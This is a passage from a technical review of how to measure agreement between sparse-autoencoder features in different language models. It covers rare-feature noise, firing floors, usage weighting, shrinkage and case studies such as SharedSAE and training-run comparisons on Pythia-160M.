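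Correcting for the number of comparisons is also simple. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba involves about 174 billion pairs. To keep the probability of any false association below 5%, a pair's exact probability would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Two features that each fire ten times in a million tokens would pass if they shared three tokens, but not two. Three shared tokens out of ten would still be weak agreement, with a phi coefficient of 0.3.

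These probabilities assume that firings are independent. If all 1,000 firings in the last column of the table come from one document, as in the earlier example of contracts and scanning errors, the true probability is far larger than 10⁻³⁴³².

Counting documents instead of tokens corrects this. With N = 1,000 documents and a = b = K = 1, Fisher's test gives a p-value of exactly 1 in 1,000, and G² falls from about 15,800 to 15.8. If documents differ greatly in length or contain copies of the same passage, the document count is still only approximate, but it is much closer than the token count.

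### Masked cosine similarity

Bricken and colleagues used masked cosine similarity to trace how features split as dictionaries become larger. The ordinary cosine similarity of two features' activations, xₜ and yₜ, is Σ xₜyₜ / √(Σ xₜ² · Σ yₜ²), which approximates their Pearson correlation when the features are sparse. For the masked version, they calculated this once over only the tokens where the first feature fires and once over those where the second fires, then kept the larger result.

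The mask makes sense for feature splitting. A narrow feature has a low correlation with its broader counterpart over all tokens, but the two may agree perfectly on the tokens where the narrow feature fires. When every firing has equal strength, masking to the first feature's tokens gives K/√(aK) = √(K/a), and masking to the second's gives √(K/b). The larger value is the square root of the overlap coefficient, so the Lao feature and its broader counterpart score 1, while their phi coefficient is 0.45.

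The measure fails for a feature with a single firing. If the first feature fires only on token s, each sum has one term, and the cosine is

xₛyₛ / √(xₛ² · yₛ²) = 1

for every feature that is active on that token, whatever its strength and however often it fires elsewhere. In the dictionaries of He and colleagues, about 50 features fire on each token. A feature with one firing in the sample would therefore have about 50 perfect partners in such a dictionary.

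Bricken and colleagues connected two features when their masked cosine similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing the variety of splits. If all activations are equally strong, one shared token puts a pair over this threshold when the rarer feature fires six times or fewer, since 1/√6 is 0.41. They left out the ultralow-density cluster, which removes many of the worst cases, but in a small sample, features with ordinary firing rates may also fire only a few times.

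Very frequent features cause the opposite problem. A feature that fires on a share p of all tokens will fire, on average, on the same share of an unrelated rare feature's tokens. Their masked cosine similarity is about √p, so it exceeds 0.4 when p is above 16%, even though the features are unrelated. Subtracting the averages, as Pearson does, removes this effect.

Bricken and colleagues matched features between their two transformers using the ordinary activation correlation, which, unlike the masked measure, penalises a difference in breadth.

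### How studies have compared the measures on SAE features

SAE studies have compared several of these measures, but mostly for purposes other than matching features between models. In one of the broadest comparisons, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and computed the Pearson correlation, the Jaccard similarity and both conditional firing probabilities for about 6 billion pairs of features from adjacent layers. They call the probability that the later-layer feature fires when the earlier-layer one does "sufficiency", and the probability that the earlier-layer feature fires when the later-layer one does "necessity".

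To test whether these measures reflect causal effects, Balcells and colleagues set the earlier feature's activation to zero and recorded how much the later feature changed. They sampled pairs from ten ranges of each measure at every pair of layers. On average, the effect increased with all four measures, but the relationship was weakest for Jaccard. Jaccard ignores activation strengths, so this is some evidence for keeping them, though the two conditional probabilities also ignore them and did better than Jaccard.

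The conditional probabilities were most useful for finding features that resemble logical combinations. For example, a feature for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two features in the previous layer, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. Balcells and colleagues judged by inspection, without a numerical score, that such links were easier to interpret than those found with Pearson or Jaccard. A necessity of 0.999 should be reported with the later feature's firing count. If that feature has fired fewer than 1,000 times, only complete agreement can give a value that high, and complete agreement is easy to reach with only two firings.

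Balcells and colleagues chose a Pearson correlation of 0.95 as the threshold for treating features in adjacent layers as equivalent. They set it by checking whether GPT-3.5's descriptions of the two features meant the same thing for pairs near a trial threshold, then adjusting the threshold accordingly. The descriptions were sometimes wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, one feature's description was about cushioning and the other's was about flat surfaces, but the first feature actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Disagreement between two descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a high correlation is false.

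Balcells and colleagues warned that the correlation between two features might be spurious if they fire together fewer than about ten times. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of feature pairs fired together ten or fewer times in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. They found a mean absolute difference of only 0.00019 between the Pearson correlations from 10 million tokens and those from 100 million, and considered the effect of the larger sample negligible. But most of the billions of correlations are close to zero in both samples, so this average would be small even if the high correlations between rare features changed a great deal.

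#### Thresholds can bring the outlier problem back

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active only when its activation was at least 20% of its maximum, and then computed their overlap measures. This threshold makes features with different scales comparable, but the result depends on each feature's strongest activation. In the example with activations of 50 and 1, only the shared token reaches the threshold of 10, so each feature has one firing instead of 20, and the Jaccard similarity rises from 1/39 (about 0.03) to 1.

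A fixed threshold can have the same effect. To reduce noise, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted GPT-2 features as active only above 1.5, and Li and colleagues required an activation above 1. Either rule would also remove all 19 unshared firings of each feature in the example. Converting activations to zeros and ones protects against large values only if the threshold keeps the weaker firings. If a researcher has good reason to discard weak firings as noise, the firing counts should include only those above the threshold, since the estimate is based on them.

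Clarke and colleagues studied groups of features that fire together within one SAE. They chose Jaccard similarity because a few features fire on very many tokens. Such a feature may fire on nearly every token where another feature does without being closely related to it, and the pair's Jaccard similarity is then low. They also compared how often pairs fired together with how often they would if the features were independent. The observed counts were more spread out than expected, with many pairs firing together less often than under independence and some more often. Pairs that fired together more often than expected became less common as dictionaries grew.

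In Gemma 2 2B, many features fired together on the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which made their associations look strong. Clarke and colleagues therefore ignored activations on special tokens for that model. Switching from Pearson to Jaccard would not have removed the distortion, because the features really did fire on the same token.

#### Agreement with geometry as a test

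Li and colleagues compared five co-activation measures on one SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. For each measure, they grouped features that tended to fire together, then compared these groups with groups based on the similarity of the features' decoder directions. The phi coefficient gave the closest agreement, and its groups were also the easiest to predict from the decoder directions.

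Li and colleagues counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature for opening quotation marks and one for closing quotation marks could then have a very high phi coefficient even if they never fired on the same token. Counting by block is suitable for finding features that share a topic, which was the study's purpose, but not for deciding whether two features are the same. The result therefore does not show that the phi coefficient is best for matching features.

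Decoder geometry is also an incomplete standard for judging which features are related. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked in Pythia-160M for pairs of features that jointly predict a third feature after the next layer. They scored each combination by how much the two features together predicted beyond what each predicted alone, and discarded combinations with too few joint firings. They then removed one feature's contribution and measured the change in the third.

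In 88.0% of the 38,125 combinations with a strong effect, neither predicting feature had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high. They occurred in 70.2% of combinations where the removed feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the third, compared with 14.5% overall. These results concern causes within one model, not equivalent features in two models. But they show that a co-activation measure can detect real relationships that decoder geometry misses, so agreement with geometry is not enough to decide which measure is better.

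#### A Jaccard similarity between sets of features

Jaccard similarity can also compare the sets of features active at a token, instead of the sets of tokens where features are active. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped the internal activations of five language models into one shared space and applied a single SAE to all of them. At each of 4,096 matched positions in a text, they compared the 32 features active for one model with the 32 active for another. The mean Jaccard similarity was between 0.591 and 0.614 for every pair of models, or about 24 shared features out of 32.

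This is strong agreement at typical positions, but it provides little information about rare features. Every position contributes 32 activations, so frequent features dominate the average. Each of the dictionary's 32,768 features fires only four times on average in such a sample. Kim and colleagues give about 0.001 as the overlap expected at random, which is roughly what one would expect if all features were equally frequent. Comparing the models at mismatched positions would be a stricter baseline, because the random overlap would then include features that fire almost everywhere.

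Kim and colleagues also give Jaccard values of 0.85 and 0.82 for two example features, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities. Readers need the underlying counts to judge these values, because 0.85 could come from 17 shared tokens out of 20 on which at least one model activates the feature, or from 1,700 out of 2,000.

### Size of agreement and strength of evidence

Two features can have a high G² or a tiny exact probability without agreeing closely. Suppose two features each fire 10,000 times in a million tokens and share 1,000 of those tokens. Random placement would give about 100 shared tokens, so the features are clearly associated. Their G² is about 2,975, or 19 times that of the pair with seven matches out of ten. But each feature fires without the other on 90% of its tokens, and their phi coefficient is only 0.09. Ranking pairs by G² or exact probability alone can therefore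 put a weak match between frequent features above a much closer match between rare ones.

The lower end of a confidence interval comes closest to combining observed agreement and number of firings, because it rises with both. For the three pairs in the earlier table, the lower ends of the Wilson intervals are 0.21, 0.40 and 0.996, a sensible order that ranks the single coincidence last. But a lower end of 0.40 can come from seven matches in ten or from about 430 in 1,000. The features might agree very closely in the first case, and more text could confirm it, but the sample has already ruled that out in the second.

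A researcher therefore needs at least two figures for each pair. One is the activation correlation or the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly the two features agree. The other is an exact probability, adjusted for clustered firings and the number of candidates, which measures the evidence against coincidence. When the activation correlation is the main measure, the researcher should also report the effective number of firings, because Fisher's test uses only counts and can't detect when one strong token dominates the correlation.

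Two features that score well on both figures may still be different features. For example, no formula can distinguish the Lao feature from the broader one if the sample contains no text on which they differ.

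## Should rare features be excluded, down-weighted or reported separately?

Reporting rare features separately is usually the best choice, because it shows how well they agree between models without adding their noise to the figures for frequent features. A researcher can also exclude them by setting a minimum firing count, give them less weight, or pull their estimates towards a typical value. Each of these alternatives reduces noise but changes what the result describes.

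Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 frequent features, which fire 1,000 times each in the sample and have an average best-match correlation of 0.8. It also has 1,000 rare features, which fire five times each and average 0.4.

| Treatment | Average correlation | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | The typical feature |
| Firing floor of 10 | 0.80 | The typical frequent feature |
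| Usage-weighted average | 0.798 | The feature behind a typical firing |
| Separate bands | 0.80 and 0.40 | The typical frequent and the typical rare feature |

All these figures are correct, but the floor excludes half of the dictionary and usage weighting gives that half almost no weight. A reader who sees only "0.80" would not learn that half of the features match much less well.

### Firing floors

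A floor on the number of firings is simple to apply, needs no statistical model, and removes the matches most likely to be due to chance. If firings fell on random tokens, ten per feature would be enough to keep nearly all chance correlations at 0.1 or below. Applying the floor to both features of a pair also helps when searching for a best match, because it removes the very rare candidates that cause most of the high chance correlations.

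Excluding features that fire fewer than a minimum number of times limits the results to part of the dictionary, and that part depends on the sample size. A minimum of ten firings corresponds to a rate of 1 in 10,000 in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but 1 in 10 million in a sample of 100 million. Two studies with the same minimum can therefore describe very different features. If a researcher enlarges the sample and keeps the minimum, rarer features enter the analysis, and the average correlation may fall even though each estimate has become more precise.

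A study can limit this problem by reporting how many features the floor removes. Readers can then work out the best and worst cases for the whole dictionary. If a floor removes 20% of the features and 80% of the rest have a good match, the share of the whole dictionary with a good match is between 64% (if none of the removed features have one) and 84% (if all of them do).

Studies of SAE features exclude features in several ways, and some of their rules don't involve a minimum count:

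| Study | Analysis | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ognev and colleagues | Correlation of activations between two models | At least 10 firings in both models |
| Ognev and colleagues | Overlap of the 50 strongest positions | At least 50 firings in both models |
| Ognev and colleagues | How evenly four models use a feature | At least 50 firings in total |
| Luo and colleagues | Persistence of a feature's direction | At least 256 activations |
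| Cagnetta and Acevedo | Length of runs | The 1,000 most active features per layer |
| Bricken and colleagues | Feature splitting | Omits the ultralow-density features |
| Bricken and colleagues | Matching two transformers | None stated with the result |
| Lan and colleagues | Matching features across models | No minimum count, but filters on top tokens, shared matches and low correlations |

The ultralow-density features form a cluster that is almost entirely uninterpretable, with firing rates near 1 in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues left this cluster out of their feature-splitting analysis, perhaps with good reason, but they don't mention excluding it when they report a median correlation of 0.72 between their two transformers, so that median may include it.

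#### Filtering by top tokens

Lan and colleagues exclude a feature if any of its five top tokens is a space or common punctuation mark, and they keep a pair only if its two features share a top token. For their main results they also apply a one-to-one rule, which removes cases where several features share the same best match, and in most experiments they drop pairs with correlations below 0.1. When they matched layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the filter for uninformative tokens left 8,170 of 32,768 features, and the one-to-one rule reduced these to 4,796, or 15% of the dictionary.

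They suspect that features for punctuation match badly because a punctuation mark can carry information about the words before it. For example, one feature might fire on the exclamation mark after a name, and another on the exclamation mark after a word about eating. They also suggest that the text may not have been varied enough, and that more data could improve these matches.

Their results suggest that the filter removes bad matches. They compared how the matched features' directions were arranged in two SAEs trained on the same small model, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Removing features for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

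However, this filter does little to remove chance matches. If two unrelated features each fire once, on the same ordinary word, that word will be a top token of both, so the pair meets the shared-token requirement. Features that fire this rarely were probably common in these experiments. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens and SAEs that keep 16 features per token, so the 32,768 features fired about 15 times each on average, and the typical feature fired less often.

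Chance matches are unlikely to explain the study's main result about how the features' directions are arranged. A chance match pairs two unrelated directions, so it should lower the similarity score. Tripling the sample to 90,000 tokens also left most of the scores about the same. The average correlations are more vulnerable to chance matches. Lan and colleagues report an average of 0.66 for two Llama models, but this comes from 10,000 tokens and covers only the 7% of pairs that passed a set of filters, one of which uses the correlation itself.

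### Usage weighting

In a usage-weighted average, each feature counts in proportion to its firing count nᵢ:

Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

An average that weights each feature by how often it fires is the right figure for some practical questions. Suppose a researcher has written a description of every feature in one model and wants to reuse them for another. The share of firings that fall on well-matched features shows how often a description will carry over when the second model reads ordinary text. Weighting also makes the average more precise, because the noisiest correlations count least. Features that never fire have a weight of zero, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a value for their undefined correlations.

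But the weighted average provides almost no information about rare features. A feature for commas may fire many thousands of times as often as a feature for Lao script, so an average that mostly reflects punctuation can't be used to tell whether both models have learned to recognise Lao.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps every feature in the analysis but pulls its estimated correlations towards a typical value, or prior. The fewer times a feature has fired, the stronger the pull.

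For example, suppose that the well-measured features of a dictionary have overlap shares with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher can describe this spread with a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions. It has two parameters, α and β, which follow from the mean and the standard deviation:

α + β = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.2² − 1 = 5, so α = 0.6 × 5 = 3 and β = 2.

If K of a feature's n firings have a match, the updated distribution has parameters 3 + K and 2 + n − K. Its mean is the shrunken estimate:

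(3 + K) / (5 + n).

The prior has the same effect as five extra firings, three of them matched.

| Matched firings | Raw share | Shrunken estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

The single coincidence no longer scores as high as a thousand matched firings, but it still scores the same as seven matches out of ten, because the prior assumes that most features have a fairly good match. The standard deviation is therefore needed to distinguish the single coincidence from the seven matches out of ten.

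The same calculation suggests a compromise between plain and usage-weighted averages. For a feature with n firings, the shrunken estimate gives the raw share a weight of n/(n + 5) and the prior mean the rest. A researcher can also use n/(n + 5) as the feature's weight in the average. A feature with five firings then counts half as much as a very frequent one, and a feature with 100 firings counts 95% as much, so features that fire millions of times can't dominate the average just because they are frequent.

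Shrinkage can hide the difference that a study is meant to detect. Suppose that rare features do match less well, with a mean overlap share of 0.3, and that each fires twice in the sample. With the prior above, their shrunken estimates would average (3 + 2 × 0.3)/7, or 0.51. Most of their difference from the frequent features would disappear because the prior gives all features the same typical value. Fitting a separate prior for each range of firing rates avoids this. However, if the features in a range each fire only once, we can estimate the mean of their prior but not its spread, because each feature is either matched or unmatched.

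Shrinkage also doesn't correct for searching among many candidates, which raises K, or for bursts of firings, which make n too large. A researcher still has to choose matches on one half of the documents and evaluate them on the other, and use the number of documents as n if the firings come in bursts.

### Reporting by firing rate

Reporting by band means dividing features into ranges of firing rate, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 tokens and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and giving separate results for each. This keeps rare features in the results, shows whether agreement declines gradually or suddenly as features get rarer, and allows each band to be compared with its own chance level. Separate chance levels are needed because a correlation of 0.5 is much weaker evidence in a band where features fire twice than in one where they fire 2,000 times.

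For each band of firing frequency, a study should report the number of features, the number with undefined correlations, the typical correlation and the band's share of all firings. Readers can use such a table to calculate the effect of excluding features below a frequency floor or weighting features by how often they fire, but they can't recover the bands from a single average.

Bands do not make the individual estimates more precise, and features near a boundary can easily end up in the wrong band. Assigning features to bands using one part of the text and measuring correlations on another prevents the same chance firings from affecting both steps.

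### SharedSAE as a worked case

Ognev and colleagues describe their system, SharedSAE, in enough detail to compare the options on real data. They trained it on four open models of one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models share a dictionary of 32,768 features, but each has its own encoder and decoder. Feature 17 in one model corresponds to feature 17 in the others by design, so we don't need to search for the best match.

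Half the time during training, all four models jointly choose the 128 features that fire at a position, with votes scaled so that no model dominates. Otherwise, one randomly selected model chooses for all four. Each decoder also has to rebuild its own model's internal activations from the other models' feature activations, which encourages a feature to mean the same thing in every model. After training, each model can choose its features alone.

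The median correlation was 0.90 when features were selected jointly for all models and 0.79 when they were selected separately for each model. The 0.79 is better evidence of agreement between models, because joint selection makes the same features fire in all of them and so produces part of the correlation automatically.

#### What the floors do

Ognev and colleagues estimated these correlations from a sample of 300,000 positions. For each feature, they correlated its activations between every pair of models in which it fired at least ten times in each, then took the median over the pairs. They kept positions where only one of the two models fires, since dropping them would hide real disagreement. For a second measure, they listed the 50 positions where a feature was strongest in each model and counted how many positions the lists shared. This measure required at least 50 firings, because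 a feature with fewer can't fill the list.

The floor of ten removed 16% of the dictionary, leaving 27,439 features. The floor of 50 removed 36%, leaving 21,123. Of the features that passed the floor of ten, 86% had a correlation above 0.5. For the whole dictionary, the share could be anywhere from 72% to 88%, depending on how many of the removed features also have a correlation above 0.5.

For the separately trained SAEs, only 35% of matches were above 0.5, and the floor removed almost no features. SharedSAE would therefore still lead even if every feature its floor removed had failed to match.

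Excluding features with less data can change the reported median correlation. In a test on Wikipedia, the median was 0.72 for the 23,224 features that fired and 0.76 for the 12,510 with the most data, about half as many.

#### What usage weighting does

When Ognev and colleagues counted firings instead of features, the share above 0.5 rose from 86% to 96%. The middle row of this table follows by subtraction:

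| Correlation | Share of measured features | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 86% | 96% |
| Lower, but not near zero | about 11% | about 4% |
| Near zero | 3.4% | 0.1% |

If all 925 features in the near-zero group had matched perfectly, the plain figure would have risen from 86% to about 89%, and the weighted figure by only 0.1 percentage points. The weighted figure is therefore good evidence that the four models share most of what SharedSAE detects in ordinary text, but it can't show whether they share the rarest features.

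The near-zero features fired a median of 76 times in the 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for features above 0.5. Both counts are probably totals over the four models, which would be roughly 20 and 340 per model. Most features in the dictionary fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 positions in every model, so a median of 1,359 in a single model would be surprisingly high. If so, many near-zero features only just meet the minimum of ten firings, and a minimum of 50 per model would have removed most of them.

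These low correlations are hard to explain by chance in a small sample. If two models shared half of a feature's firings and each firing were independent, the probability of seeing no overlap in 20 firings would be about one in a million. Bursts of firings make an accidental zero more likely, but they would have to be severe to explain most of the group. The features are also not specific to one model, since the typical feature with a near-zero correlation has its firings spread over the equivalent of 2.7 models.

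Selection may explain some of the disagreement. When a model's features are selected separately from the other models', only the 128 strongest are kept, so a feature ranked 129th counts as inactive even if it responded. Ognev and colleagues checked this for a different group, 66 features that seemed specific to one model and had a low or undefined correlation. They turned off the selection and measured how the other models responded at the 50 positions where each feature was strongest. Of the 66 features, 41 turned out to be shared. Only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them.

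#### Categories near a threshold

Ognev and colleagues also sorted features by which models used them on at least 0.1% of positions when choosing alone. They did this once with 20,000 positions and again with 100,000:

| Models that use the feature | 20,000 positions | 100,000 positions | Median correlation (joint selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9,987 | 10,776 | 0.91 |
| Two or three | 1,877 | 1,650 | 0.85 |
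| One | 1,397 | 1,144 | 0.84 |
| None above 0.1% | 19,490 | 19,190 | 0.82 |

Of the 1,397 features that seemed specific to one model in the smaller sample, only 305 (22%) stayed in that category. Another 497 turned out to be shared, and 593 fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92% of the features used by all four models kept their category.

Most of this movement is expected from small counts. In 20,000 positions, the threshold of 0.1% is only 20 firings. If firings are independent, a feature with a true rate of 0.08% has a 19% chance of reaching that threshold, but only about a 2% chance of reaching the equivalent 100 firings in 100,000 positions. When a feature's rate is close to the threshold in all four models, a few extra firings in one of them can make it look specific to that model. Counts of model-specific features from a short sample will therefore be too high.

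#### Evidence against leaving rare features out

Requiring features to be active on at least 0.1% of positions would remove 19,190 features, or 59% of the dictionary. Their median correlation is 0.82, not far below the 0.91 for features that all four models use, which suggests that this cutoff would discard many good matches.

The 0.82 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from joint selection. It also can't cover all 19,190 features, because a correlation requires firings in at least two models, and 5,254 of the dictionary's features didn't meet this condition in 100,000 positions. At most 1,144 of those can belong to the category of features used by one model, so more than 4,000 must be in the lowest group.

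Some rare features match very closely across models. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues found features that fired 20 to 99 times in 100,000 positions and whose 15 strongest positions were the same in all four models. One fires on the word "free", one on "bar", and two on "United". The researchers selected these features for complete agreement, so the examples don't show how common such agreement is. All the published examples respond to a particular word, letter or punctuation mark, which is the easiest kind of feature to match across models.

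Results by usage are more informative. Ognev and colleagues divided the features into ten groups by usage and compared how much their 50 strongest positions overlapped, selecting separately for each model. Even the least-used tenth of SharedSAE's features had more overlap than the most-used tenth from the separately trained SAEs. This comparison doesn't depend on joint selection, but it includes only features that fired at least 50 times.

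The same breakdown explains a puzzling result for SPARC, an earlier method for training a shared dictionary. When each model chose alone, SPARC's median correlation was 0.00, yet the three pairs of models that included Gemma had medians of 0.74 to 0.77. Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, so those pairs could be compared only on some 7,500 frequent features. The other three pairs covered 25,000 to 31,000 features, most of them rare, and had medians of 0.00. Frequent features agreed fairly well and rare ones hardly at all, but the overall median hid the first result and a high floor would have hidden the second.

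### Comparing features of similar frequency

Ognev and colleagues tested how much agreement frequency alone would produce. They sorted each model's features into ten groups by usage and shuffled the features within each group 100 times. This paired frequent features of one model with unrelated frequent features of another, and rare features with unrelated rare ones. The shuffled correlation was typically about 0, and the 50 strongest positions typically had no overlap. The real results exceeded those of all 100 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

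Matching by frequency makes the test stricter because some features fire very often in every model, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If all features were equally frequent, two models choosing 128 of 32,768 features at random would share an average of 0.5 features per position, and four models would share almost none. The frequency-matched shuffles gave about 3 shared features out of 128, compared with 59 in the real data.

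The difference is larger for measures of how evenly the four models use a feature, which range from 1 (only one model uses it) to 4 (all use it equally). SharedSAE scored 3.88 and 3.90 on two such measures, compared with 3.65 and 3.43 for the frequency-matched shuffles. A shuffle over the whole dictionary might combine features that fire 1,000, 100, 50 and 10 times, which would score only 1.3 and make SharedSAE's result look far more impressive than it is.

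Shuffling whole features rather than single tokens keeps every burst intact. But ten groups may be too coarse for rare features, since the lowest group could contain one feature with 10 firings and another with 40, and the phi coefficient between them can't exceed 0.5. A typical chance correlation of 0 also doesn't rule out a few very high values, so for the rarest group it would be more useful to report how often a shuffled pair's correlation exceeds 0.5.

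Studies that search for a best match need a different test. A researcher can cut the text into passages of equal length, shuffle the order of one model's passages, and repeat the whole search. This misaligns the two models' activations but preserves each feature's frequency and most of its bursts. Shuffling the candidates' labels would not change the result, because the search would find the same candidate under a new label.

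### A floor on documents

Requiring at least ten firings per feature works well against chance correlations when firings are scattered at random, but not when they come in bursts. Suppose that every feature fires on one run of ten consecutive tokens, such as a long web address, and that these runs fall at random in a sample of 300,000 positions. Among 32,768 unrelated candidates, an average of 1.2 would have a run that overlaps a given feature's run by at least half, giving a phi coefficient of 0.5 or more. If each feature's ten firings were scattered instead, a match this strong would almost never occur.

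This is an extreme case, and SharedSAE largely avoids the problem because it compares each feature only with its fixed counterparts. For the separately trained SAEs, counterparts were found by searching, so bursts could have raised their correlations. If so, SharedSAE's real lead would be larger than the reported one.

A better rule is to require that each feature fire in a minimum number of separate documents. Ognev and colleagues used text in passages of about 350 positions, so a sample of 300,000 positions has around 860 passages. Even in the unfavourable case where each feature fires throughout five randomly chosen passages, a search would turn up an average of only 0.03 unrelated candidates with a phi coefficient of 0.6 or more. Five documents would therefore be a reasonable minimum for a sample of this size, provided that the researcher counts copies of the same text only once and does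 the same for passages from the same document. Larger searches need a higher minimum.

Ognev and colleagues count distinct passages for six features but do not set a minimum, and Lan and colleagues set no minimum for either firings or documents. The six counts show why a minimum number of passages would be useful. For five of the features, the 50 strongest firings came from 30 to 43 passages in each of the four models. For the sixth, which responds to programming, they came from only eight or nine passages, and a single passage supplied up to 44% of them. All six features would pass a minimum of 50 firings, but the evidence for the programming feature is much weaker.

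Requiring features to fire in a minimum number of documents also removes some real ones. A feature that responds to a character in a novel may fire hundreds of times in that book and nowhere else, however large the sample. A report should list such features in a separate band, with their document counts, so that readers can see how many there are.

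## Are rare features shared less between models, or only harder to measure?

SAEs learn rare features less reliably than frequent ones, so some rare features would fail to match no matter how much text a researcher used. Short samples add measurement error. But most of the evidence about reliability comes from SAEs trained on the same language model, so it does not show whether different language models share fewer rare features.

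### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a study finds an average best-match correlation of 0.7 for frequent features and 0.4 for rare ones. If rare features are only harder to measure, their true average could also be 0.7. Sampling noise can lower a measured match: a pair with a true overlap share of 0.7 will share only one of three firings 19% of the time. Noise can also raise a measured match when the best match is a coincidence. Both errors shrink as the researcher adds evaluation tokens, the text used to compare the finished SAEs, so in that case the measured average for rare features should move towards 0.7.

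If SAEs learn rare features less reliably, the average will stay near 0.4 however many evaluation tokens the researcher adds. Training adjusts a feature mainly on the tokens where it fires. In 500 million training tokens, a feature with a firing rate of 1 in 1,000 fires 500,000 times, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 fires only 500 times. With so few examples, what the SAE learns may depend heavily on its random starting weights.

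One language model could also represent a rare concept that the other never learned. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same language model rules this out, because any disagreement must then come from the SAEs.

### Matching features by their weights

When two SAEs are trained on the same model, a researcher can compare their features without any evaluation tokens. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and the researcher can compute the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A rare feature's direction is known as exactly as a frequent one's, so firing counts do not affect the precision of the comparison.

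High similarities are also much less likely to arise by chance than high activation correlations between rare features. Pythia-160M represents each token with 768 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The highest cosine between one direction and 32,768 random candidates would average only about 0.15. Directions in real SAEs are not spread evenly, so their chance level is probably somewhat higher.

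This method does not work directly across models. Suppose a second model had the same activations as the first, but rotated by R, so that h′ = Rh. An SAE for the second model could then use the direction Rd wherever the first model's SAE used d, and its features would fire on the same tokens with the same strengths. Yet the cosine between d and Rd could have any value, including 0. A researcher could estimate R by running both models on the same text, but the comparison would then depend on a token sample again. Separately trained models also differ by more than a rotation.

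Even within one model, similar directions do not guarantee similar activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and proportional activations. Some studies therefore also compare encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires.

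### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe EleutherAI's comparison of SAEs on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the two SAEs' features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights.

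Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. EleutherAI's blog post describes the same design and threshold but gives 53%, and neither account explains the difference. For a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared.

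EleutherAI also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and counted how often each feature of one SAE fired in 10 million tokens. The most frequent features tended to recur in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest in none. But many features that appeared in only one SAE fired more often than features that appeared in all nine. EleutherAI suspects these frequent but unshared features come from feature splitting and from absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some tokens. Two SAEs can divide common material differently even with plenty of training examples.

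Some of the unmatched features were specific and easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned counterpart, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, but it shows that a training run can miss a meaningful, narrow feature.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the clearest breakdown by firing rate. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M using 500 million tokens, then paired features from separate runs by decoder direction. The last column below is the firing rate they report multiplied by the number of training tokens.

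| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity | Approximate firings during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 50–1,200 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 1,200–27,000 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 27,000–600,000 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 600,000–13 million |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 13 million–296 million |

Similarity rises with firing rate from each row to the next. More evaluation tokens could move a few features between rows but would not change the similarities. The rarest group has only 127 features, but its low average is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation within the group is 0.280, so the standard error of its mean is about 0.025 if the features are independent.

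Still, most poorly matched features are not extremely rare. Song and colleagues report that 2,743 of 16,383 matched pairs had a similarity below about 0.58. Even if every feature in the rarest group were in one of these pairs, the group would account for less than 5% of them. Raising the group's mean similarity to 0.837 would increase the whole dictionary's average by only about 0.0025.

These similarities seem to track meaning. A language model rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the descriptions of matched features agreed. Pairs with similarities above about 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those between 0.07 and 0.11 averaged 1.71.

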